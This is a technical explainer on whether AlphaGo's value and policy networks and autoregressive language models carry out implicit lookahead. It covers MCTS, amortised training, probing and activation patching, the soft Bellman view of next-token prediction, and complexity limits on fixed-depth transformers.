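# Implicit and explicit lookahead: do value networks and language models represent the future?

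## What the networks and the search each do

Lookahead means choosing an action by considering its future consequences. Game-playing programs usually do this explicitly. They generate possible future positions one by one, evaluate them, and pick a move based on the results. A neural network can play without this search. It takes in a position, runs once through a fixed number of layers (a forward pass), and returns a move or an evaluation of the position. The lookahead is implicit if the forward pass uses information about future steps without an outside procedure generating those steps.

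AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind published in 2016, combined neural networks with an explicit search, so it is a good case for studying how much of the search's work the networks had already learned to do. The same question applies to language models, which produce text one piece at a time, even though the early words of a rhyming couplet or a proof often fit words that come much later.

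### One Go position

In October 2015 AlphaGo played five formal and five informal games against Fan Hui, the European champion. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) shows what each part of the program computed in a position from one of the informal games, with AlphaGo to move as Black.

The value network estimated the chance of winning for every position that Black could reach in one move, using a single forward pass for each. The tree search simulated continuations and produced a count of how often it had tried each move, an average value for each move, and a principal variation, which is the best line it had found for both sides. Fan Hui did not play the reply that this line predicted, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the predicted one.

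Whatever the value network had picked up about the next ten plies (a ply is one move by one player), it output only a winning percentage. That number contains no moves, so nobody could have compared it with Fan Hui's reply.

AlphaGo had a second network for choosing moves. This policy network had 13 layers and gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on the moves of strong human players. The value network had almost the same structure, with 14 hidden layers, but it output a single number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). DeepMind trained it on the results of self-play games.

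The search also uses rollouts, in which a much smaller policy, built on local patterns of stones, picks moves for both sides until the game ends with a winner under the rules of Go. This policy plays badly, but it needs only 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, so it can finish an entire game in about a millisecond.

Even when AlphaGo's networks played "without search", their input included the results of a little explicit lookahead. Two of the input planes marked the points where a move would win or escape a ladder, a running capture in which one side keeps threatening a chain of stones as the other side extends it across the board. A small dedicated search computed these planes before the networks ran.

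### One simulation, step by step

AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of continuations by repeated simulation and averages the evaluations found below each move. The root is the current position, and each branch is a move *a* from a position *s*. Each branch stores a prior probability P from the policy network, a visit count N, and a mean value Q.

A simulation starts at the root with **selection**. At each position it follows the move that maximises value plus a bonus:

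chosen move = argmax (Q + u)

Q is the mean value stored on the branch. The bonus u is a constant (5 in AlphaGo) times P, times the square root of all visits to the position's moves, divided by 1 + N. It favours moves that have a high policy-network probability and that the search has seldom tried, and a move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it.

For example, suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 80 visits and a mean value of 0.2. Move B has a prior of 0.1, 4 visits and a mean value of 0.1. A's bonus is about 0.31 and B's is 1.0, so the next simulation tries B despite its lower value. After 20 more visits to B, its bonus falls to about 0.22, and if its mean value hasn't risen, the search returns to A.

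Selection continues until it reaches a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree, where **expansion** may add a new position. AlphaGo waited until a move had around 40 visits before adding one, and adjusted this threshold to match the speed of its hardware. It then ran the policy network once on the new position to get priors for the moves available there.

The **evaluation** of a leaf combines the two ways of judging a position:

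V = (1 − λ)v + λz

Here v is the value network's output, z is the result of one rollout (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and λ sets the mix. AlphaGo used λ = 0.5. If the value network gives 0.4, the leaf scores −0.3 when the rollout ends in a loss and 0.7 when it ends in a win. A single rollout is very noisy, so the search averages over many.

In the **backup**, the simulation retraces its path. It adds one to the visit count of each move and recomputes the move's Q as the mean of the leaf evaluations from all simulations that have passed through it. The next simulation starts from the root with the updated numbers.

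When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues preferred this to the move with the highest Q because a few outlying evaluations affect visit counts less. The match version of AlphaGo kept searching if the most-visited and highest-Q moves were different moves.

Much of what the search returns about the root position is an average of the value network's outputs for positions further down the tree. The search adds the rules of the game, which generate those positions, and a policy for choosing which of them to explore.

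### What AlphaGo Zero changed

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a successor program that replaces the two networks with one, written (p, v) = f(s). A shared tower of 39 or 79 layers, depending on the version, feeds a policy head that outputs the move probabilities p and a value head that outputs the predicted outcome v. The input s no longer includes the ladder planes, only the stones, the last few board positions and the colour to play.

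AlphaGo Zero also dropped rollouts, so it evaluated each leaf using v alone, and it expanded every leaf on the first visit. Selection and backup stayed almost the same. During training, it ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and the network learned to match the search's move choices and predict the winner. Researchers call this kind of training amortisation because the network learns to give directly an answer that search would otherwise have to compute each time.

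Without rollouts, the network and the search are easier to compare, because the same network evaluates the root and every other position in the tree except finished games, which are scored under the rules. If the value head were perfect, searching below the root could not improve on its evaluation of the root.

### Would AlphaGo without its search be a planner?

AlphaGo can still play without search by choosing moves straight from the policy network's probabilities. People disagree about whether such a program plans. An unusually clear exchange about this appears in the comments on Carlsmith's (2021) post *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which collects other people's assessments of his draft report.

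Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, compared AlphaGo with and without MCTS. The full program makes better decisions by simulating the consequences of different moves, which he was happy to call planning. He saw no sense in which the network alone plans. His test was whether more time can improve the decision. The search can keep improving its decision by running more simulations, but waiting longer doesn't change the network's output, which is already fixed by its training.

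Another commenter was not convinced, and argued that the network might be running something like simulations internally. With enough size and training it eventually would, the commenter thought, because the simplest circuit that scored well would be one that did. Garfinkel doubted this, but he granted that, on a looser definition of planning, a forward pass could carry out computations roughly equivalent to MCTS. He still thought eight layers were far too few, because planning tends to need many sequential steps.

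AlphaGo's policy network has 13 layers, not eight, and AlphaGo Zero's tower has up to 79. The objection still mostly holds for the original AlphaGo, though. The filter sizes that Silver and colleagues give imply that the policy network's score for a point can depend only on the board within 13 lines of it, while opposite edges are 18 lines apart. Information from further away has to come through precomputed inputs such as the ladder planes. AlphaGo Zero's deeper tower doesn't have this limit.

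Another reply in the thread disputed that a network would need to reproduce much search, since the first few positions searched bring most of the benefit. Carlsmith wanted a definition of planning that left out improvement over time. On his account, a system plans if it does something like simulation and its output depends on that simulation in the right way, though he agreed that shallow networks would struggle to do much of this in practice.

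Garfinkel's test identifies explicit search, but it can't distinguish a network that runs a short, fixed lookahead inside its layers from one that only matches patterns, because more time doesn't change either network's answer. Telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network.

### Language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. This resembles AlphaGo's policy network playing alone. By default, the system doesn't search a tree, score unfinished text with a value head, or generate several continuations and keep only one.

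Developers can add a lookahead stage to a language model. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a training method in which the model unrolls its hidden states (the vectors of activations at each layer and position) several steps ahead before it outputs a token. The method beat standard next-token training on structured puzzles such as Sudoku. An ordinary model has no such stage, so any lookahead it does must happen within the forward passes that produce each token.

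Rhyme shows why people suspect that language models plan ahead. The last word of a couplet has to rhyme with the last word of the line before. A model might choose the rhyme early and write the line to lead up to it, or it might write without a target and use whatever rhyme is available at the end. Both methods can produce the same couplet. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls the first method latent planning, in which an internal representation of later text shapes the text before it.

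### Four claims about encoding the future

The claim that a network "encodes the future" can mean at least four things, and people often cite evidence for one as support for another.

1. The network's output reflects future consequences.
2. Its hidden states contain specific future steps that an observer can read.
3. Those states affect what the network does.
4. The network compares alternative futures.

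A network's behaviour can show that its output reflects consequences. In games the usual measure is Elo, a rating scale on which a gap of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one. The chance that player *a* beats player *b* is 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)), where *a* and *b* are their ratings, so a player with a 230-point lead has a 79% chance of winning. (The AlphaGo paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would give 64%, but the 79% it reports matches the usual version.) A high rating for a network playing without search means that its moves tend to turn out well, but doesn't show how the network finds them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn that the shape is usually good and play it without representing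 any later move.

Researchers look for specific future steps using probes, which are small models trained to read a given piece of information from hidden states, such as the move that will be best two plies later. If a probe succeeds on positions it has not seen, the hidden states contain that information in some form. The probe has to be simple, often a linear map, because a powerful one could compute the answer itself from the board. Researchers also need to compare its accuracy with how well the answer can be predicted from the input alone.

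Even if a well-controlled probe can predict a model's future tokens, that doesn't prove the model is planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. They add that probes are known to pick up information that a model never uses.

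Showing that the states matter therefore requires an intervention, and the standard one is activation patching. Jenner and colleagues applied it to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine in the AlphaZero line. They ran the network on a "clean" puzzle and on a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. Then they repeated the clean run, but replaced the activations at one square and one layer with those from the corrupted run. If the network's confidence in the right move falls sharply, the replaced activations held information that the network used to choose the move. They measured the effect as the drop in the right move's log odds, where a drop of 1 takes a move from 50% to about 27%.

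The corrupted board has to be similar to the original, because a very different one would alter activations throughout the network and the patch wouldn't isolate anything. The researchers therefore generated many small changes and kept those that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on a weaker version of the network, so that the patch would target what the stronger network computed and the weaker one missed.

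Patching may miss effects spread over many components, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). In that work, probes found information about the opponent's moves even where patching gave no conclusive causal evidence. A bad final move also doesn't prove that look-ahead was missing. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles on which a chess network's learned priors override its look-ahead.

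For language models, Hanna and Ameisen require that the representation of a planned word cause the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to produce a context that fits the word (backward planning). In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would not be backward planning, because the word in between, "is", would be the same for any capital. The definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires an internal feature to encode the later token and influence the tokens that precede it.

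None of this yet shows that a network compares alternatives. MCTS records the comparison, since every candidate move at the root has its own Q and N. For a network, researchers would have to find at least two different continuations represented for the same decision, with some evaluation attached to each, and show that changing one of those evaluations shifts the choice. This is difficult with current tools, partly because researchers need to know which future they are looking for. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that had a single winning move and that Leela solved, reasoning that lookahead along some other line would be hard to demonstrate without knowing the line. Their design suits looking for the best continuation, but a network could represent and use that continuation without ever comparing it with another.

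## What the training targets ask a network to know

Training pushes a network's outputs towards a target, such as the result of a game or the next word of a text. We can find out how much lookahead this involves by asking what a network that hit its target perfectly would output. For the networks in this report, that output depends on everything that could happen later.

### With perfect values, one ply is enough

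Go and chess are games of perfect information, which means that both players see the whole position and luck plays no part. Every position s in such a game has an optimal value v*(s), the result if both sides play perfectly from there on. Silver and colleagues define it by working back from the end of the game. In a finished game, v*(s) is the actual result for the player to move, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In any other position,

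v*(s) = max over moves a of −v*(s′)

where s′ is the position after move a. The minus sign appears because v*(s′) is the value for the opponent, who moves next. This is the minimax rule, under which each side picks the move that leaves the other side worst off.

Go and chess have too many possible continuations for a computer to apply the rule to a whole game. For Go, the AlphaGo paper gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, which makes roughly 10^360 sequences. For chess, it gives 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, which makes more than 10^123 sequences.

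If a value network computed v* exactly, though, a player could run it once on each position reachable in one ply, flip the signs, and pick the move with the highest value. By the minimax rule, that value equals v*(s), so the move preserves the value of the current position. The same holds on every later turn, so a player who starts from a won position wins without ever looking more than one ply ahead.

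So if deeper search makes such a player stronger, the network's values must be wrong somewhere. The size of the improvement is a measure of that error, but it reflects only errors that change which move ranks first. If two moves are truly worth 1 and −1 and the network values them at 0.1 and 0, its estimates are badly off, but it still picks the right move, so search can't improve the choice. The improvement can also understate the error because a search with limited time misses some of the network's mistakes.

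### A value depends on who plays the moves

Nobody knows v* for Go, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network on something it could sample. The value of a policy p is the expected outcome when p chooses the moves for both sides:

v^p(s) = E[z], where z is the result of a game that starts at s and continues with moves drawn from p

A toy game shows how far this can be from the optimal value. The game lasts two plies and ends with a score between 0 and 1 for the first player, which the second player tries to minimize. The first player chooses between move A, which allows replies worth 0.9 and 0.2, and move B, which allows replies worth 0.6 and 0.5.

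| How the second player replies | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Finds the best reply 80% of the time | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Always finds the best reply | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The 0.34 is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9. A value network trained on random games would give A and B the same value, which is correct for random games, but A is a blunder against a strong opponent.

In this example, B has the higher value against any opponent better than a coin flip, but with other numbers a network can match its training target exactly and still pick the worse move. If B's replies were worth 0.4 and 0.3, A would be worth 0.34 against the 80% player and B only 0.32, although B would still be better under perfect play, by 0.3 to 0.2.

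Searching one ply deeper fixes this, because the search evaluates the replies separately. MCTS fixes it gradually, as its simulations concentrate on the stronger reply. If 80 of the 100 simulations that pass through A go to the reply worth 0.2, A's mean value is 0.34, and further simulations pull it towards 0.2. Silver and colleagues note that with unlimited simulations the averages converge to v*.

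The value network relies on two approximations, v ≈ v^p ≈ v*. Its estimate v may not match the policy's true value v^p, and v^p may differ from the optimal value v*. An improvement from search can come from either gap, so it doesn't by itself show that the network learned its target badly.

### What AlphaGo's value network learned from

DeepMind trained a stronger policy network for these games by starting with a copy of the network that imitated human players and having it play against earlier versions of itself. Each update made the moves it played in won games more likely and those in lost games less likely. Neither side searched, so every move came from a single forward pass.

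DeepMind then generated over 30 million games and took one training position from each. A game was built up as follows:

- The program picked a random move number U between 1 and 450.
- The human-imitating network played the first U − 1 moves.
- The program played one legal move completely at random.
- The stronger policy played both sides from there to the end.

The training example paired the position just after the random move with the final result. The noisier early moves made the positions more varied.

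Training minimised the squared error between the network's output v and the result z. If the stronger policy wins from some position with probability w, the expected error is

w(1 − v)² + (1 − w)(1 + v)²

and this is smallest when v = 2w − 1. For a 70% chance of winning, the best output is 0.4. That number takes in every game that could follow, in proportion to how likely the policy is to play it, even though each training example contains one result and none of the moves that led to it.

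An earlier attempt shows that a network can predict such a target well on its training data without learning to judge positions. DeepMind first trained the value network on complete games from KGS, an online Go server. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, and the network memorised the results of games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When it was trained on only one position per game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

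The second attempt produced a value network that can substitute for many simulated games. DeepMind compared it with the average outcome of 100 rollouts per position, using positions from human expert games. One forward pass was nearly as accurate as rollouts by the stronger policy and used 15,000 times less computation.

All of this describes the AlphaGo that played Fan Hui in 2015. The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had a value network trained differently. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues, that network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, and DeepMind repeated the procedure several times.

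### AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero went further and used the search to produce both of its targets. For every position in its self-play games, the program stored the game's winner z and a vector of search probabilities π. The probability for a move is proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count at the root and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, and as τ approaches 0, the probability of the most-visited move approaches 1.

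The network's outputs, move probabilities p and value v, were trained together with the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the same squared error as before, but now the games come from players who search at every move. The middle term is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and the network's. The last term penalises large weights θ to limit overfitting, with c = 0.0001.

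Suppose 1,600 simulations split 1,200, 300 and 100 among three moves, so that π is 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, while the network had given those moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The cross-entropy is 0.96. Its minimum is 0.70, reached only when the network's probabilities equal the search's. Training therefore moves probability towards the first move, whether or not the player who made that move went on to win the game.

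The targets of the different versions are easy to mix up:

| Output | Target | What chose the moves in the games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's value network, 2015 | Game result | Policy network without search |
| AlphaGo's value network, 2016 | Game result | AlphaGo with search |
| AlphaGo Zero's value head | Game result | MCTS |
| AlphaGo Zero's policy head | MCTS visit counts | MCTS |

The value head is trained to predict who wins the game, not to match the search's own estimate of the position. The search affects this target only by choosing the moves. The policy head's target is much more detailed because it gives a probability for each legal move in every position.

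### Amortisation

Silver and colleagues describe the training as a form of policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The search improves the policy, and each new round of search uses the network trained on the previous round. A new network replaced the one generating the games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it, with both using search.

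In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview, Jang explains why this amortises the search. Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher who had just rebuilt AlphaGo on his own, draws a curve of win rate against the number of simulations. The network plays at a base level with no simulations and at a higher level with 1,000. If its weights are trained to predict what those 1,000 simulations recommend, the network can start at the higher level without running any, and another 1,000 lift it further.

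Jang finds it remarkable that a network of ten layers can approximate the result of a very deep search. By his count, the network can carry out only ten steps in sequence, though each step does a great deal in parallel.

Part of his explanation is that the value head's task is easier than it might seem. The exact board 100 moves from now is close to unpredictable, because a single stone can change everything that follows. But predicting who will win means averaging over a huge number of such futures, and an average can be stable even when the details aren't. He compares this to weather forecasting, where people want to know where a hurricane is going, not the wind speed at every point. If he's right, a value head could be very accurate without representing any particular line of play.

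The argument depends on the search being better than the network, which isn't guaranteed. Jang gives an example in which the policy is good but the value head is not. If the programs always resign early, the training data may lose its examples of finished positions, and the value head becomes inaccurate on them. Its errors at the leaves then spread up the tree, and the search recommends worse moves than the policy alone would. Too few simulations can also make the search worse than the policy, because the results are noisy. AlphaGo Zero had a partial safeguard against early resignation. DeepMind disabled resignation in 10% of its self-play games to check how often the program resigned games it could have won.

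Even when the search is good, amortisation may leave the network well short of the search's answer, because the network's size and training limit how closely it can match that answer. Jang drew his curve freehand and told listeners not to read anything into its shape. Testing the network without the search would measure how much of the search's strength it has absorbed.

The loss doesn't settle whether the network matches patterns or looks ahead inside its layers, because it depends only on p and v.

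### The next word as a sum over endings

Developers train a language model by showing it a text up to some point and adjusting it to give the actual next token a higher probability. This training involves no opponent or search. Each training target is a single token, but the correct probability of that token depends on everything that could come after it.

Suppose a sentence begins "For lunch she ate" and can end only with "an apple", with probability 0.3, or "a pear", with probability 0.7. Only "apple" can follow "an", so the correct probability of "an" as the next word is 0.3, the probability that the noun after it will be "apple".

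In general, the correct probability of a next token is a ratio of two sums:

P(next token is y | text so far) = (total probability of all texts that continue with y) / (total probability of all texts that continue in any way)

If the 0.3 splits into 0.2 for "an apple" and 0.1 for "an orange", "an" still gets 0.3. After "an", "apple" gets 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. Multiplying 0.3 by two thirds gives 0.2 for the whole phrase. Predicting one token at a time loses no information, because every distribution over whole texts corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, and vice versa.

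Computing the sums directly is hopeless for ordinary text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different continuations of 20 tokens.

A next-token predictor can sometimes take every possible ending into account without listing the texts. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) constructs such a predictor from a sampler, a program that turns random codes into texts. The sampler has to be monotone, meaning that codes in increasing order produce texts in alphabetical order. Suppose there are 1,000 codes, of which the first 700 produce "a pear" and the last 300 "an apple". All texts that start with "an" are adjacent in alphabetical order, so their codes form one unbroken block. The predictor finds each end of the block by binary search, trying a code in the middle and halving the range each time, which takes about ten trials. The block's share of all the codes, here 30%,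 is the probability of "an".

A trained network may have an even simpler way to predict "an". If a phrase is common in the training data and "an" follows it 30% of the time, the network can learn to give "an" a probability of 0.3 without representing apples. Frequencies help less with a sentence nobody has written before. If the text has just described a woman picking a red fruit to make cider, a network could raise the probability of "an" because it has worked out that the fruit is an apple, or because it has learned a loose association between cider and "an". The output would look much the same in both cases, so researchers look for the later word in the hidden states.

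### The soft Bellman equation

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show that the sum over endings has almost the same form as the minimax rule. An energy-based model gives each complete response a single score R and makes the response's probability proportional to exp(R). Turning these scores into probabilities requires summing over all possible responses. An autoregressive model, the ordinary kind of language model, scores one token at a time. They also show how to convert each kind of model into the other.

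Write q(s, y) for the score, or logit, that a model gives to token y after text s. Write r(s, y) for the part of the whole-response score that arises when y is added. Then

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y), summed over all tokens y

Nothing follows the token that ends the response, so q = r there. The general equation for q is the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. In an ordinary Bellman equation, the value of a choice is its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, and the value of a situation is the value of the best choice available. The soft version replaces "best" with a log-sum-exp, which counts every choice and gives more weight to better ones.

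In the fruit example, suppose the entire reward comes at the last word and equals the log of the phrase's probability. The value of having written "an" is then log(0.2 + 0.1) = −1.20, and the value of having written "a" is log 0.7 = −0.36. Applying a softmax to these values gives the correct probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7. With a hard maximum, "an" would be worth only as much as its best ending, log 0.2 = −1.61, and would get a probability of 0.22.

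Playing Go requires finding the best continuation, whereas predicting the next token requires the total probability of all the continuations that begin with it. A language model could give "an" exactly the right probability without having settled on "apple" or "orange", so researchers looking for a single "planned" word might find nothing even though the model's output reflects the future correctly.

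The equation implies that every language model contains a value function, but only in a weak sense, because the conversion works for any q, including the logits of a network with random weights. Subtracting V from those logits gives some reward function r, for which the random network is an exact soft-Bellman solution. The equation is informative only when something outside the network fixes r in advance, such as the true distribution of texts or a reward chosen by developers.

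When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, they choose a reward R. They usually train the model to increase the expected reward while penalising it for moving away from its original distribution. The optimal distribution multiplies the original probability of each complete response by exp(R) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the reward is 1 for "an apple" and 0 for "a pear", and the original probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The new weights are 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.7, so the correct probability of "an" rises from 0.3 to 0.54. The increase comes entirely from the word that follows, since "an" has no reward of its own. Blondel and colleagues describe this kind of training as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one. It closely resembles AlphaGo Zero's training on search results, because in both cases a system that picks one step at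 a time learns from a judgement about whole sequences.

### Targets that nobody can compute

The conversion between whole-text scores and next-token scores holds for functions of any complexity. But a real network has a limited size, and for some texts it cannot compute the correct next-token probabilities.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a simple example using documents of the form "The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97". These are easy to write, since the writer picks two primes and multiplies them. A reader going from left to right sees the product first, so predicting the rest correctly requires recovering factors that the writer already knew but the text reveals only later. For 8,633 that takes a minute with a pencil, but for numbers with many hundreds of digits nobody knows an efficient method on ordinary computers. If factoring is as hard as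 most people believe, every ordinary language model must therefore do badly on long enough documents of this type.

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result by constructing distributions in which a complete string is quick to score but the probability of the next symbol is NP-hard to compute. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient solution. The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes a logical formula true.

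A simplified version of the idea goes as follows. Each text consists of a formula followed by an assignment that makes it true, and all such assignments are equally likely. One formula in the paper is

(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)

If A1 is true, both halves hold for all 8 assignments of the other variables. If A1 is false, A4 must also be false, and A2 can't be true while A3 is false, which leaves 3 assignments. The correct probability that the first symbol after the formula is "true" is therefore 8/11. Checking one assignment is quick, but the prediction depends on how many assignments work, and the number of possible assignments doubles with each extra variable.

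Lin and colleagues also show that it would be impractical to get around this by storing every answer in the weights in advance. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the number of parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. This holds however the model is trained, so unlimited data and computing power during training wouldn't help.

### Limits from fixed depth

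These results apply to any model that does a modest amount of computation per token. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is further restricted because its number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1 or, in the other variety, if at most k are. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their size grows only polynomially with input length and their depth stays constant. The paper proves that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a uniform version of this class, in which a simple program generates the circuit for each input length. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only logarithmically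 with input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision well beyond what anyone would use in practice.

Intuitively, transformers were designed to do as much as possible in parallel, which makes them fast to train but limits how many dependent steps they can do in sequence. If certain widely believed conjectures hold, a forward pass can't exactly solve systems of linear equations of every size, or decide whether an arbitrary grammar generates a given string. Merrill and Sabharwal also list AI planning among the problems it couldn't solve.

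Their bound doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. A language model that writes out intermediate steps runs a new forward pass for every token, so it can carry out a longer sequence of dependent steps than its layers allow in one pass. The result is therefore most relevant to implicit lookahead.

The gap is even wider for board games. To study how their difficulty grows, theorists generalise them to n × n boards. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that finding the winner in generalised chess takes time exponential in the size of the board, and Robson proved something similar in 1983 for Go under the basic ko rule, which bans immediate recapture. Every problem in uniform TC⁰ can be solved in polynomial time, so no single transformer of fixed depth can compute v* exactly on boards of every size. This conclusion doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

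### Why larger boards don't settle the 19×19 case

A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements of stones, or about 10^172. In principle, a table could list the value of each (plus whatever history the ko rule needs), and a circuit of small, fixed depth could look the answer up. The table would be too large to fit in the universe, but the theorems describe how the work grows as n increases and set no minimum for any particular n. They can't show that 79 layers are too few for 19×19 Go, or how many would be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise note that their result doesn't rule out a practical transformer solving hard problems when the inputs are small.

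The theorems are also about exact answers in the worst case. A Go program only has to do well in positions that arise in games, and in most of those it doesn't need the exact value to find a good move. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang wonders whether the success of such small networks means that something is missing from the usual understanding of computational hardness. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, gives a simpler explanation, that hard problems usually have a lot of structure and the worst cases rarely come up. This is enough to account for AlphaGo. Jang agrees that the program doesn't solve Go exactly, so its success doesn't conflict with any theorem.

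The theory therefore leaves open whether a real network approximates v* well almost everywhere or only in the kinds of position that appeared in training. AlphaGo Zero's training suggests that the second possibility deserves attention. Ladders can decide a game and are among the first things a human beginner learns, but Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that the program learned them only much later in training. A perfect value head would have to judge every ladder correctly, since v* depends on how each one ends. We can't infer from this whether a trained network does so, or whether it would do so by following the ladder across the board or by some shortcut that usually gives the same answer.

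## How well the programs play when search is removed

Switching off the search and letting the network play is the most direct way to measure how much of the search the network has absorbed. A network with exact values would need only one ply of lookahead to play perfectly. Real networks play much worse without search, and how much worse depends on how the network picks its moves and how long the version with search is allowed to run.

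### AlphaGo with parts missing

DeepMind first tested play without search using the policy network that it had strengthened through self-play. The network sampled each move from its output probabilities and won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Pachi ranked 2 amateur dan on the KGS server and ran 100,000 simulations per move. According to Silver and colleagues, the best earlier network, which learned only from human games, had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

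So one pass through the 13-layer network picked better moves than 100,000 of Pachi's simulations. But those simulations used much cruder knowledge of Go than AlphaGo's, and the network's input already contained the results of the ladder search.

The value network predicted results nearly as accurately as rollouts by the strong policy did, but predicting results accurately isn't the same as playing well. DeepMind therefore ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed. Each version had 5 seconds per move on the same type of machine. Versions without the policy network took their move priors from a much simpler policy based on local patterns.

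| Source of move priors | Evaluation of leaves | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Policy network | Rollouts only | 2416 |
| Policy network | Value network only | 2177 |
| Local patterns | Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Local patterns | Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network | None (no search) | 1517 |
| Local patterns | Rollouts only | 1457 |

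The version without search is rated 1,373 points below the full program, which corresponds to winning about one game in 2,700 against it. It used the network that imitates human players, which is weaker than the one that won 85% of its games against Pachi. It still won 55% of its games against Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move.

The full program won 99% of its games against the version that evaluated leaves with the value network alone, and 95% against the version that used only rollouts. Silver and colleagues think the two methods complement each other because the value network approximates the outcome of games between strong players, while rollouts give the exact outcome of games between weak players.

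The search with fast rollouts won 61% of its games against the search with the value network. This is surprising because the value network had predicted results more accurately than the same rollouts when DeepMind tested both on positions from human expert games. But a search also visits the strange positions that follow bad moves, and the value network may judge those less accurately.

A network's strength without search is also a poor guide to how useful it is within a search. AlphaGo's self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the human-imitating policy when neither used search, yet AlphaGo played better when its search used the human-imitating policy. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on a single best move.

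A network's speed also affects how well it plays with search. A larger policy network, which averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, won 69% of games against the match version's network when both played without search. Inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

### AlphaGo Zero's network on its own

AlphaGo Zero's policy head learned only from searches, so it should have absorbed more from them than AlphaGo's human-imitating network, which never learned from a search. In the final tournament that Silver and colleagues report, AlphaGo Zero's network without search always played its highest-probability move and reached a rating of 3,055. With search and 5 seconds per move, the program reached 5,185.

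Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network would win about one game in 210,000. No tournament could confirm a rate that low, so it's safer to conclude only that the network would almost never win.

The network comes much closer to an older program. The distributed version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144 in the same tournament, using 176 GPUs and a full search for 5 seconds per move. The AlphaGo Zero network, using one forward pass per move, was only 89 points behind, which corresponds to an expected score of 37%.

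Yet search still added more to the new program than to the old one. The distributed AlphaGo's rating in the first paper was 3,140, almost the same as in the second, so the two rating scales seem comparable. The gap between playing with and without search grew from about 1,620 points to 2,130. The comparison is imperfect because the hardware and the networks both changed. A better network also improves the evaluation of every leaf in the search tree, so progress in the network needn't make search less useful.

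Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings, not their ratio, so the network's 3,055 against the full program's 5,185 doesn't mean it has 59% of the program's strength. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change that percentage without changing any predicted result. We can use ratings to measure how many points search adds, or how much search a weaker program needs to match the network, but not what fraction of the search the network contains.

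### The extra ply in "value network only"

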